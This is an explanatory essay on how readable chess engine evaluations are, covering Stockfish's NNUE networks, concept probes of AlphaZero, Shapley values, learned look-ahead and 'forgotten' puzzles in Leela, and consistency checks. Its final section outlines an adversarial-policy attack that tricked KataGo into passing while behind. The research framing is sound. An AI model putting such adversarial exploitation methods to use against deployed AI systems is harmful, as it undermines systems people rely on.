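A much smaller network may have been enough to beat the hand-crafted evaluation. In the forum thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation* (2026), Peshkov says that Minifish, an engine with only 64 neurons, beat Stockfish's full hand-crafted evaluation. Peshkov thinks even 16 would surpass any evaluation written by hand. But one user in the 2023 thread complained that NNUE is a black box that gives "pure strength" but sacrifices style.

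### The network in Stockfish 19

Stockfish's networks grew considerably after 2020. Xu's network of May 2023 widened the first layer from 1,024 numbers per king to 1,536, and Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a later source file, sets the width at 3,072. By then each list had 22,528 inputs, because the mirroring leaves 32 king squares and the kings now count as an eleventh kind of piece. The first layer therefore has about 69 million weights (22,528 × 3,072), more than six times as many as in 2020.

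In November 2025, the developers added a new type of input for pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square the second stands on (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). After the rook move to d7 in the example, one input represents the rook's attack on the c7 pawn and another its attack on the e7 pawn. Earlier networks had to infer such attacks from each piece's square. The new inputs gained about 2 Elo in short games and 7 in very long ones.

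People were again choosing chess concepts for the evaluation, but training determined how the network used them. Some concepts turned out to be unnecessary. In February, sscg13 (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*) removed the inputs for attacks on kings, saving 13 megabytes with no measurable loss of strength. In April, anematode (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*) added inputs for pawns that run into other pawns.

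The network in Stockfish 19 is the sixteenth version of the architecture. It adds inputs for pairs of pawns and drops some redundant attack inputs. Its training accounts for the error introduced when the finished weights are rounded to small integers. Stockfish 19 also has only one network. Version 16.1 had introduced a second, smaller one to score easily decided positions quickly, roughly the job the hand-crafted evaluation had done in its last years. The developers removed the small network in May 2026 because it did badly in some of those positions. A few days later, Nurnberg (2026) deleted "simple eval", a count of material that had helped decide which network to use (*Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*).

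### What a reader can still make of it

Anyone can still read how the network works. The source code gives the size of every layer and the rule for updating the sums after a move, and the search is written in ordinary code. The trainer is also public, as is a script that ranks versions of a network saved during training by playing them against each other. Leela's data is available under an open licence. With enough computing power, an outsider could train a similar network from scratch.

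However, knowing how a network was trained does not always explain how it behaves. In August 2026, less than three weeks before the release of Stockfish 19, the developers adopted a network trained with a different optimiser, the part of the trainer that decides how far to move each weight, so that training would be faster and use less memory. The new network had fewer zeros among its internal numbers, which made it slower because the engine can skip zeros. It was also slightly weaker in short games and stronger in very long ones. tony (2026), who made the change, wrote in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* that it was "unclear what exactly causes" either effect.

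Tuned linear evaluations had several of the same problems, and in these respects the network differs from them only in degree. Bonanza had more than four times as many weights as the 2020 network, though most of them were zero. Machines set the weights in both cases, and the developers of Texel and Slow Chess could not explain all of theirs either. Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation was already nonlinear, because its king danger term squared its total. A person could in principle work out the network's score by hand. For the rook ending, this takes about 24,000 additions and multiplications, which would take eight or nine working days at ten seconds each.

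After those eight or nine days, though, the person would have a score but no explanation of it. The hand-crafted evaluation is different in kind, because someone working through it calculates named quantities along the way, such as mobility, king danger and the bonus for a passed pawn. The network's inputs have names, but the 512 numbers that come out of the first layer and the 64 in the layers after it do not.

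The numbers that the first layer produces have no names, and their order doesn't indicate what they measure either. If someone swapped the 97th and 98th weights in every column of that layer, the matching constants, and the weights that the second layer applies to those two numbers, every position would get exactly the same score as before. In Texel, swapping the rook bonus and the bishop bonus would produce a different engine. Even when the value of one of Texel's weights is odd, the code shows which feature it applies to and how it enters the score.

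Texel's weight for a queen on b7 is odd, but it is a single number. The 2020 network has 64 columns of 256 weights for a queen of one's own on b7, one column for each square the king can occupy. Each of these 16,384 numbers contributes to a sum whose effect depends on the other pieces and on three more layers, so none of them is the value of the queen on b7.

Stockfish can still print a value for each piece in a position by removing the piece, scoring the position again and taking the difference. This shows how much the piece affects the network's score in that position, but unlike the entries in the table for Shannon's formula, the values need not add up to the score. In the earlier example with a limit of 127, removing either piece lowers the number by only 27, although removing both lowers it by 127.

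The neural network also changed how developers correct mistakes. The developer of Slow Chess could try a new named term with a single run of the tuner. Stockfish's network had no threat weight that developers could raise, so to improve how it handled threats, they designed thousands of new inputs, trained a new network and tested it in games. The project took more than half a year.

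## What is found inside neural chess engines, and does it settle the move?

Researchers have searched the unlabeled numbers inside neural chess engines for concepts that people can name, such as king safety, and for procedures, such as looking ahead. They have found signs of both. They have also found thousands of positions in which one network ranks the winning move first partway through its calculation and then outputs a different move.

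### Probing for Stockfish's concepts

AlphaZero trained without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked whether it had still arrived at human ideas. They looked for the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-crafted evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins.

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each one produces 16,384 numbers for a position. These numbers are its *activations*. Weights stay the same from one position to the next, while activations change. A *probe* is a small separate model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. Here the probes for numerical concepts were weighted sums, like Shannon's formula with activations in place of features:

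predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

McGrath and colleagues fitted these weights to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of them to zero. They then tested each probe on 30,000 new positions and scored it by

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0. If a concept typically varies by 40 centipawns around its average, a probe with an r² of 0.75 is typically off by 20.

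The probe's success means little unless the probe is simple. The activations may hold nearly all the information about the position, so a powerful probe could compute king safety itself, and its success would not show that AlphaZero does. As a control, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's raw input. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the input, the network must have done some of the computation.

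The probes could read many concepts from AlphaZero's network. They predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to read from layer to layer, so the network was working out some consequences of the opponent's next move without any search. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at any layer. The penalty used to fit the probes may be part of the reason, because it works against concepts that involve many squares at once.

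Even the probes' worst errors had a pattern. In all 12 of the extreme cases where a probe scored the position too favourably for White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its quiescence search will play it out. AlphaZero's search has no equivalent, so its network has to account for the capture, and the probe's score seems to reflect this.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

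A concept that a probe can read may have no effect on what the network does. An extreme case is the number of pieces on each side, which probes could read from every layer at every stage of training, even at the start, when the network's weights were random and it could not play chess. The count was readable because the input contains the pieces.

A probe may also detect something that only occurs alongside the concept, a concern Österlund also had about tuned weights. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

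To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. On a chessboard, it is hard to change only one concept. Suppose White can capture a black queen that is shielding the black king from attack. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so the experiment changes two concepts at once. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may create a combination of activations that no real position would produce, and the network's response to it may be meaningless.

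A concept can also be hard to read in a layer even though the network has used it. In AlphaZero, the r² for threats and for material imbalance peaked in the early layers and then fell steeply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either used the information and discarded it or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another network but interpreted it quite differently. Their network is a transformer, the type used in modern language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without search. They used expert-labelled positions to probe it for six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 85% of the time. By layer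 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, which is close to guessing if positions with and without the concept are equally common.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers represent chess in an "alien" way. They may be right, but the explanations offered for AlphaZero would also fit. Near the end of its calculation, a network that only has to choose a move may no longer need a record of who controls the centre, even if that helped determine the choice.

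Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, making memorised openings useless. The accuracy of their best method fell by 4 to 11 points, depending on the concept, with knight outposts dropping from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were trained on standard positions, so the drop could be due to the probes rather than the network. Probes trained only on Chess960 did about as badly, though they had just 240 training positions.

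### Dividing up a score

Stockfish 14.1 allowed a more direct comparison because it contained both a hand-crafted evaluation and a neural network. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran both on 100,000 positions to estimate how much each concept contributed to the scores. Because the concepts overlap, the researchers used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among them.

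The method is easier to follow with pieces than with concepts. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied it to the pieces in positions scored by Stockfish 17.1. In the simplest example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4 against a king on c7 and a queen on c6. The position is level. Spinnato scored it with every combination of the three pieces other than the kings:

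| Pieces present besides the kings | White's winning chances |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook on e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| Rook on e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| All three | 50.0% |

The three pieces can be placed on the board one at a time in six possible orders. The rook on e4 comes first in two of the orders and adds 48.3 points each time. In one order it comes after the other rook and adds 1.7, and in another it comes after the queen and adds 26.0. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 21.7. The average over the six orders is 28 points, which is the rook's Shapley value. The other rook also gets 28, and the queen gets −56.

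These three values add up to zero, which is how far the full position is from 50%. Removing the pieces one at a time from the full board, as Stockfish does for its printout, would give 21.7, 22.3 and −49.7, which do not add up to zero.

The results can be informative. In one of Spinnato's positions, a white pawn on f4 has a value in Black's favour, because without it White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions. But the number of combinations doubles with every piece, and a full board has over a billion, so Spinnato's program tries at most 10,000. When a combination is an illegal position, the program gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it counts it as a draw. The scores also come from the whole engine, including its search. A piece's Shapley value therefore summarises how the engine would score many altered positions, but doesn't show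 how it calculated the score of the real one.

For the two evaluations in Stockfish 14.1, Pálsson and Björnsson used concepts in place of pieces. Instead of winning chances, they measured how much of the variation in the scores a weighted sum of the concepts could explain, again as r²:

| Concept | Hand-crafted evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
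| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Seven others together | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | **0.749** |

The first column adds up to 1 because the hand-crafted score is the sum of these concepts. Judging by the second column, they seem to account for about three quarters of the variation in the network's scores. But elsewhere the paper says that a weighted sum of the same concepts explains less than half of it, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. On either figure, much of what the network does matches no concept in the old evaluation.

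Such a table is easy to misread, as king safety shows: its value for the network is less than a quarter of its value for the hand-crafted evaluation, yet the network evidently does account for it. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-crafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network's evaluation was more realistic. This suggests that the network assesses king safety differently from the rules Stockfish's developers wrote, and better. The network also detected forks and mating attacks that the hand-crafted evaluation could detect only with search.

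Probes and Shapley values can test only the concepts that someone thought to include. With *sparse autoencoders*, researchers extract features first and look for their meanings afterwards. The autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero in any one position. The longer list helps because networks compress their features so heavily that they overlap in the same activations, as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains.

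*Playing Dumb* (2026) used this method on Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths, and turned 1,024 numbers into 16,384 features. Features that reproduce the activations accurately may still have nothing to do with chess, so the researchers also checked how well individual features matched 93 labelled chess concepts. To test whether the network uses the matching features, they tried to steer its play by altering some of them.

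### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

Even a complete list of the concepts in a network would not explain how the network uses them to choose a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for part of that process in the *policy network* of Leela Chess Zero, which gives each legal move in a position a probability. The full engine uses these probabilities to guide a search. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off, and the network alone still had a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

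The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each one.

In one of the puzzles, White plays a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A player who sees this coming has to think about h4 before moving the knight. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network does something similar with *activation patching*:

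1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the position that spoils the combination, such as adding a piece. Run the network again and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle once more, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with the saved ones.
4. See how far the probability of the winning move falls.

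Jenner and colleagues measured how far patching a square lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A large fall means that the square held information the network needed at that layer. At layer 10, patching the square where a piece lands on the third ply (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They expected large effects from the square they had altered and from the square of the first move. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

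The researchers then used *ablation*, which means setting part of the network to zero. A transformer passes information between squares through components called attention heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third-ply square back to the first-ply square. When the researchers zeroed the single weight linking those two squares, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had much less effect.

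Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. A "knight head", for example, links squares a knight's move apart. If the third ply is a knight move, knight heads could help work out what the knight would do on its new square. Cutting the links from that square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

Finally, a probe predicted the landing square of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. This result alone shows only that the network contains the information, but patching and ablation show that the network depends on it.

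Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests and found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh ply, where they were weak. In puzzles with two promising lines, spoiling the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. The mechanism also depended on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move and the third ply went to a different square, and much less in other cases.

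Cruz's results for the opponent's replies also show that being able to read information from a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. Probes could decode those replies from the activations, but when a reply landed on a square of its own, patching that square had no significant direct effect. The network may use the information indirectly, in a way that patching doesn't detect, or it may not need it.

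### Look-ahead or memorised patterns?

One commenter on Jenner's post introducing the paper thought all this evidence was compatible with pattern recognition. On this view, the network has learned from many examples that the knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. The pattern requires h4 to be available, so the network has to check that, and spoiling the activations for h4 would hurt the prediction even if the network never works through the moves in turn.

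The commenter proposed a test to distinguish looking ahead from relying on patterns. A network would be trained both to choose moves and to detect forced mates, but one type of mate would be left out of the second task. A network that looks ahead could still recognise that mate by following its own moves to the end, while one that relies on patterns could not. Jenner replied that networks can fall anywhere between memorising one arrangement of pieces and running a fully general search, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. Jenner cited the attention heads, which do similar work in a broad range of positions, as evidence against pure memorisation.

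The critic later tested the existing network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Leela's policy network chose the right first move in just over half of them. But in the forced mates where it had found the first move, Leela estimated White's chances of winning at only about 40%, regardless of the mate's length. If it had detected the mate, the estimate should have been close to 100%. One of the paper's researchers replied that these problems were so hard that Leela probably got many first moves right partly by luck. The researchers had tried to avoid this in their own data by dropping every puzzle that a weaker network could solve.

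The two sides ended up with fairly similar views. The researcher thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that it might occasionally help to solve a puzzle. Filtering had reduced the paper's 900,000 puzzles to 22,500 difficult ones that Leela solved. The paper gives strong evidence that information about future moves affects Leela's output on those puzzles, but much weaker evidence that Leela has a general method for working through unfamiliar lines.

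### The forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the same network got wrong, and found many in which it had the right answer partway through its computation.

Sandmann and colleagues used the *logit lens*. The part of the network that turns activations into move probabilities normally receives only the last layer's output. The logit lens gives it an earlier layer's output instead, to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Each layer in Leela also rescales the activations, so the researchers kept the rescaling steps and set everything else in the later layers to zero.

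To check that the results made sense, they had the layers play chess against one another. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, these were some of the ratings when each one always played its top move:

| Network stopped after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the whole network) | 2,268 |

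Play improves with nearly every layer, and the intermediate choices look like moves a chess player would consider. In one puzzle, the top-ranked moves were greedy captures in the early layers, a check at layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice in the final output.

In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using Jenner's criteria for difficulty, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of its own later moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move was played. In the forgotten puzzles, the network could therefore finish the combination but did not choose its first move.

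In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, its own estimate of the winning chances is higher after the correct move than after the move it chooses.

Two findings count against luck as the explanation for the right moves found in the forgotten puzzles. Luck could play a part because the middle layers play at around 1,000 Elo, and a weak player who favours checks and captures will find many sacrifices by chance. But in 63.4% of these puzzles the right move still ranks first halfway through the last layer, long after the network has stopped playing like a beginner. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and still found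 signs of look-ahead.

Patching produced the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. These tests suggest that look-ahead was working and that something later in the network overrode it.

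### A preference for safe moves

Since the network so often replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it they turned to Stockfish 8's hand-crafted evaluation, the same source that McGrath and colleagues had used. For each layer and each concept they calculated

concept preference = Σ (probability of the move) × (change in the concept after the move)

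Suppose one move improves the safety of the player's king by 20 centipawns and another reduces it by 40. If a layer gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 centipawns. If a later layer shifts to 90% and 10%, the preference rises to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14 centipawns.

Play was aggressive in the early and middle layers, with high values for threats against the opponent and danger to the opponent's king. In the late layers, it shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

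To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues used *steering*. They found the direction of change in the activations that would raise the network's preference for a concept, then pushed the activations the opposite way. They calculated these directions from ordinary positions, not puzzles. The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and acted on layer 13, just before the last layer. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions helped far less on the general set.

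This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates how many it causes. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve more of them whatever the cause of its mistakes. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so it was not just recovering forgotten solutions. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

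Leela's policy network learns to match the results of searches, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on the puzzles would therefore have taught the network the solutions rather than the mistakes. These positions probably never came up in training, and cautious moves usually worked well in the positions that did. The last layer, where most of the forgetting happens, makes the network about 600 Elo stronger overall, so removing it would do more harm than good.

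### From the circuit to the move

Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism might predict that the network would play the solution in all 32,249 puzzles in the two sets. That prediction would be wrong for 27% of them, even if the description of the mechanism were entirely correct, because other parts of the network also affect the move. Deep Blue's random move in 1997 also overrode a sound choice, but a bug caused it, whereas Leela's bias toward safe moves usually helps.

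These results all concern the policy network without external search, but Leela normally plays with search. With enough search, the engine solves the forgotten puzzles, because it can follow the sacrifice and find that it wins. The preference still slows it down, because the search initially explores a winning move less if its probability is low. On forgotten puzzles, the engine needs more search with the final layer's probabilities than with those of the layer before, though the final layer helps on solved puzzles.

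Anyone who examined only the look-ahead circuit would have missed this failure, because the circuit was working correctly. Watching the network play would not have revealed it either, because the network misses the combination both when it finds the solution and then loses it and when it never finds it. Sandmann and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only by looking at the moves each layer ranked highest.

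Their work also makes part of the network's behaviour more predictable. Without search, the network is especially likely to go wrong when the winning line needs a sacrifice. In the general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. Stockfish 14 also had trouble with a sacrifice in Plaskett's puzzle, but the likely cause there was a search rule that anyone could read in the code.

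## Do readable systems behave more predictably in tests?

Stockfish 15.1, from 2022, still contained both the neural network and the hand-crafted evaluation, and users could switch between them while keeping the same search. This made it unusually well suited to comparing a readable system with an opaque one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested both settings and Leela Chess Zero with the same checks.

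No human plays well enough to judge whether these engines' scores are right. But some pairs of positions must have the same value, so if an engine scores the two very differently, we can tell that at least one score is wrong without knowing which.

### Positions that should score alike

| Check | Change to the position | Why the value should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Position mirroring | White and Black trade places, including whose turn it is | Both sides play by the same rules |
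| Board transformations | Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | Only pawns and castling give the board a direction |
| Forced moves | Play the only legal move | The player had no choice |
| Recommended moves | Play the engine's own best move | The score already assumes the best play |

Fluri and colleagues made the last check a little looser than the others by not counting tiny differences as failures, because scores drift slightly as a game goes on and the outcome becomes less uncertain. For the check that transforms the board, they used random positions with four pieces a side. They took the positions for the other three checks from the middlegames of master games.

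Centipawns are a poor unit for these comparisons. A rise from −200 to 200 turns a likely loss into a likely win, while an equal rise from 200 to 600 only makes a likely win more likely. Fluri and colleagues therefore converted every score into the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which runs from −1 to 1. If an engine gives a player a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, the score is 0.20. If it gives the same player 25% and 30% in the mirrored position, the score is −0.05, so the two scores differ by 0.25.

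### The same strength, or the same amount of search?

A stronger engine will probably be more consistent, so the engines had to play equally well. Fluri and colleagues let Leela search 400 positions per move and adjusted Stockfish's search until each version scored about half the points against Leela in at least 1,000 games. With the network, Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move. With the hand-crafted evaluation it needed about 4.1 million, or fifty times as many. They then ran the hand-crafted version again with only 81,000. These are the shares of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.25:

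| Check | Network, 81,000 positions | Hand-crafted, 4.1 million | Hand-crafted, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformations | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the version of Stockfish with the readable, hand-crafted evaluation looks more consistent than the version with the neural network. It failed about a third as often on three of the checks and somewhat less often on forced moves, though with a stricter limit of 0.05 it failed more often on forced moves (15.6% versus 11.1%). With the same amount of search, this advantage disappeared. The two versions were about level on recommended moves and mirroring, but the hand-crafted one failed twice as often on forced moves and more than three times as often on transformed boards. Fluri and colleagues call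 this slight evidence that the extra search matters more for consistency than the evaluation does. The evidence seems stronger than that, at least for these two versions of Stockfish.

The design of the two evaluations probably explains the results in the mirroring row. The hand-crafted evaluation subtracts Black's total from White's, so swapping the sides should change only the sign of the score. By 2022 the network's input also represented the board from each player's own side. If neither evaluation can fail this check by itself, nearly all the failures must come from the search, which was the same in both versions.

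The hand-crafted version's trouble with transformed boards also has a likely cause in the code, where the piece-square tables give bonuses that depend on how far up the board a piece stands. Turning a board without pawns upside down changes these bonuses, even though the position is equivalent. Someone who had read the tables could have predicted that this version would struggle here. So the readable evaluation failed in a more predictable way, though it also failed more often.

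### How the order of moves gets into the score

Méndez and colleagues ran similar checks on more than 40,000 positions in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), and every type of check found some deviations in Stockfish 15. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues got the same results when they repeated the work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), but they suspected that the search depth of ten plies was too shallow for the results to mean much. All four titled players they interviewed agreed that the depth was too shallow.

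Searching deeper did not help on the original positions, many of which were random boards or composed problems. On positions from real games, a depth of 20 removed most of the differences, though some large ones remained. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish scored White at +0.66 at that depth. The mirrored position should have scored −0.66 but scored −2.17. A few plies deeper, the two scores agreed again.

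Martin and colleagues then went into the source code to find the cause. Stockfish lists the legal moves in an order that depends on which squares the pieces stand on, so a position and its mirror image produce different lists. The order affects which branches the search cuts off. Martin and colleagues edited the move generator so that both positions listed their moves in matching order, and counted how often the difference in score fell to exactly zero:

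| Positions | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.4% | 10.0% |
| From games on Lichess | 64.5% | 4.9% |

At depth 10, the researchers had found the cause of most of the differences. At depth 20, the same edit eliminated few of the differences but reduced about half to less than 0.4 of a pawn. In more than 3% of the random positions, Stockfish found a checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

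Martin and colleagues call this a feature, not a bug, because forcing the moves into a matching order would slow the engine down and gain nothing. The distinction may not matter much to a user who wants to know what a score means. The search is ordinary code, and reading it led to an explanation, but the explanation does not let anyone predict which positions will go wrong at depth 20 or by how much.

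An opaque system can do far worse on such checks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 500 pairs of pawnless positions, each made up of a position and its 180-degree rotation. Even the best model scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal. But these models were not built to evaluate chess positions, so their failures are weak evidence about opacity itself.

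### A cleaner comparison

An engine can also be consistent without being correct. One that scored every position as 0 would pass all four checks. Fluri and colleagues could not measure correctness on their random boards because those had eight pieces and tablebases cover at most seven. With three pieces a side instead of four, they could have looked up the true result of every position.

The engines also scale their scores differently. Leela gives a score of exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced mate, while Stockfish does so whenever the odds are lopsided enough. This inflates Stockfish's differences, so its failure rates are not comparable with Leela's. Scale may also affect the comparison between the two Stockfish versions. Both used the same formula to turn centipawns into winning chances, but it may suit the network's scores and not the hand-crafted ones. If hand-crafted scores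 are smaller for the same winning chances, their differences will look smaller too.

A cleaner experiment would first compare the two evaluations' scores on the same positions without search. It would then add search in steps, using the same search sizes for both versions and listing the moves in the same order. It would also fit a separate conversion from scores to winning chances for each evaluation, using that evaluation's own games.

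Even then, the two evaluations would differ in size and training as well as in readability. Fitting the readable evaluation's weights to the network's training data would narrow this gap, but the readable evaluation would still be much smaller, and size may be hard to separate from readability.

The checks measure how steady an engine's scores are, and none of them involves a person reading anything. But the case for readable systems is that a person can look at the parts and predict what the system will do.

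### Do visible weights help people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 people in four experiments. The model predicted New York apartment prices instead of evaluating chess positions, but it was a weighted sum like Shannon's. Participants saw an apartment, guessed what price the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

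Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, and everyone given a model saw the same predictions. The model's presentation varied only in whether it used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model.

The two-feature model was simple enough to work out in one's head, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see these weights were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions, so in this narrow sense being readable made the model more predictable.

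For ordinary apartments, participants who could see the workings of a two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those who used an eight-feature model with hidden workings, although following them more closely would have improved their own estimates.

The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $1,050,000 for the three bathrooms, more than for all the floor space, which is far too much for a one-bedroom home. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

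The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't seen the message, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

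In the first two experiments, people found the model with eight visible weights harder to predict than any other version, including those with hidden weights. Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation had hundreds of weights, far more than the model in these experiments.

The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and a chess programmer with a week to work on it might do much better. The researchers themselves did better when they designed the trap apartments. They looked at the weights, noticed that the model overvalued bathrooms, and asked what sort of apartment would expose this. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Österlund did much the same with Texel's penalty for a queen on b7. Visible weights seem to help people who are looking for failures but do little for people deciding whether to believe a prediction they are given.

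### How a weak player beat KataGo

An opaque system has no such weights to inspect, so people have to test it to find its failures. Random tests can miss many of them. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for boards on which Leela gave inconsistent outputs, they found differences above 0.5 on 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards, compared with 0.05% of random ones.

The most striking failure came from Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights.

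The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack.

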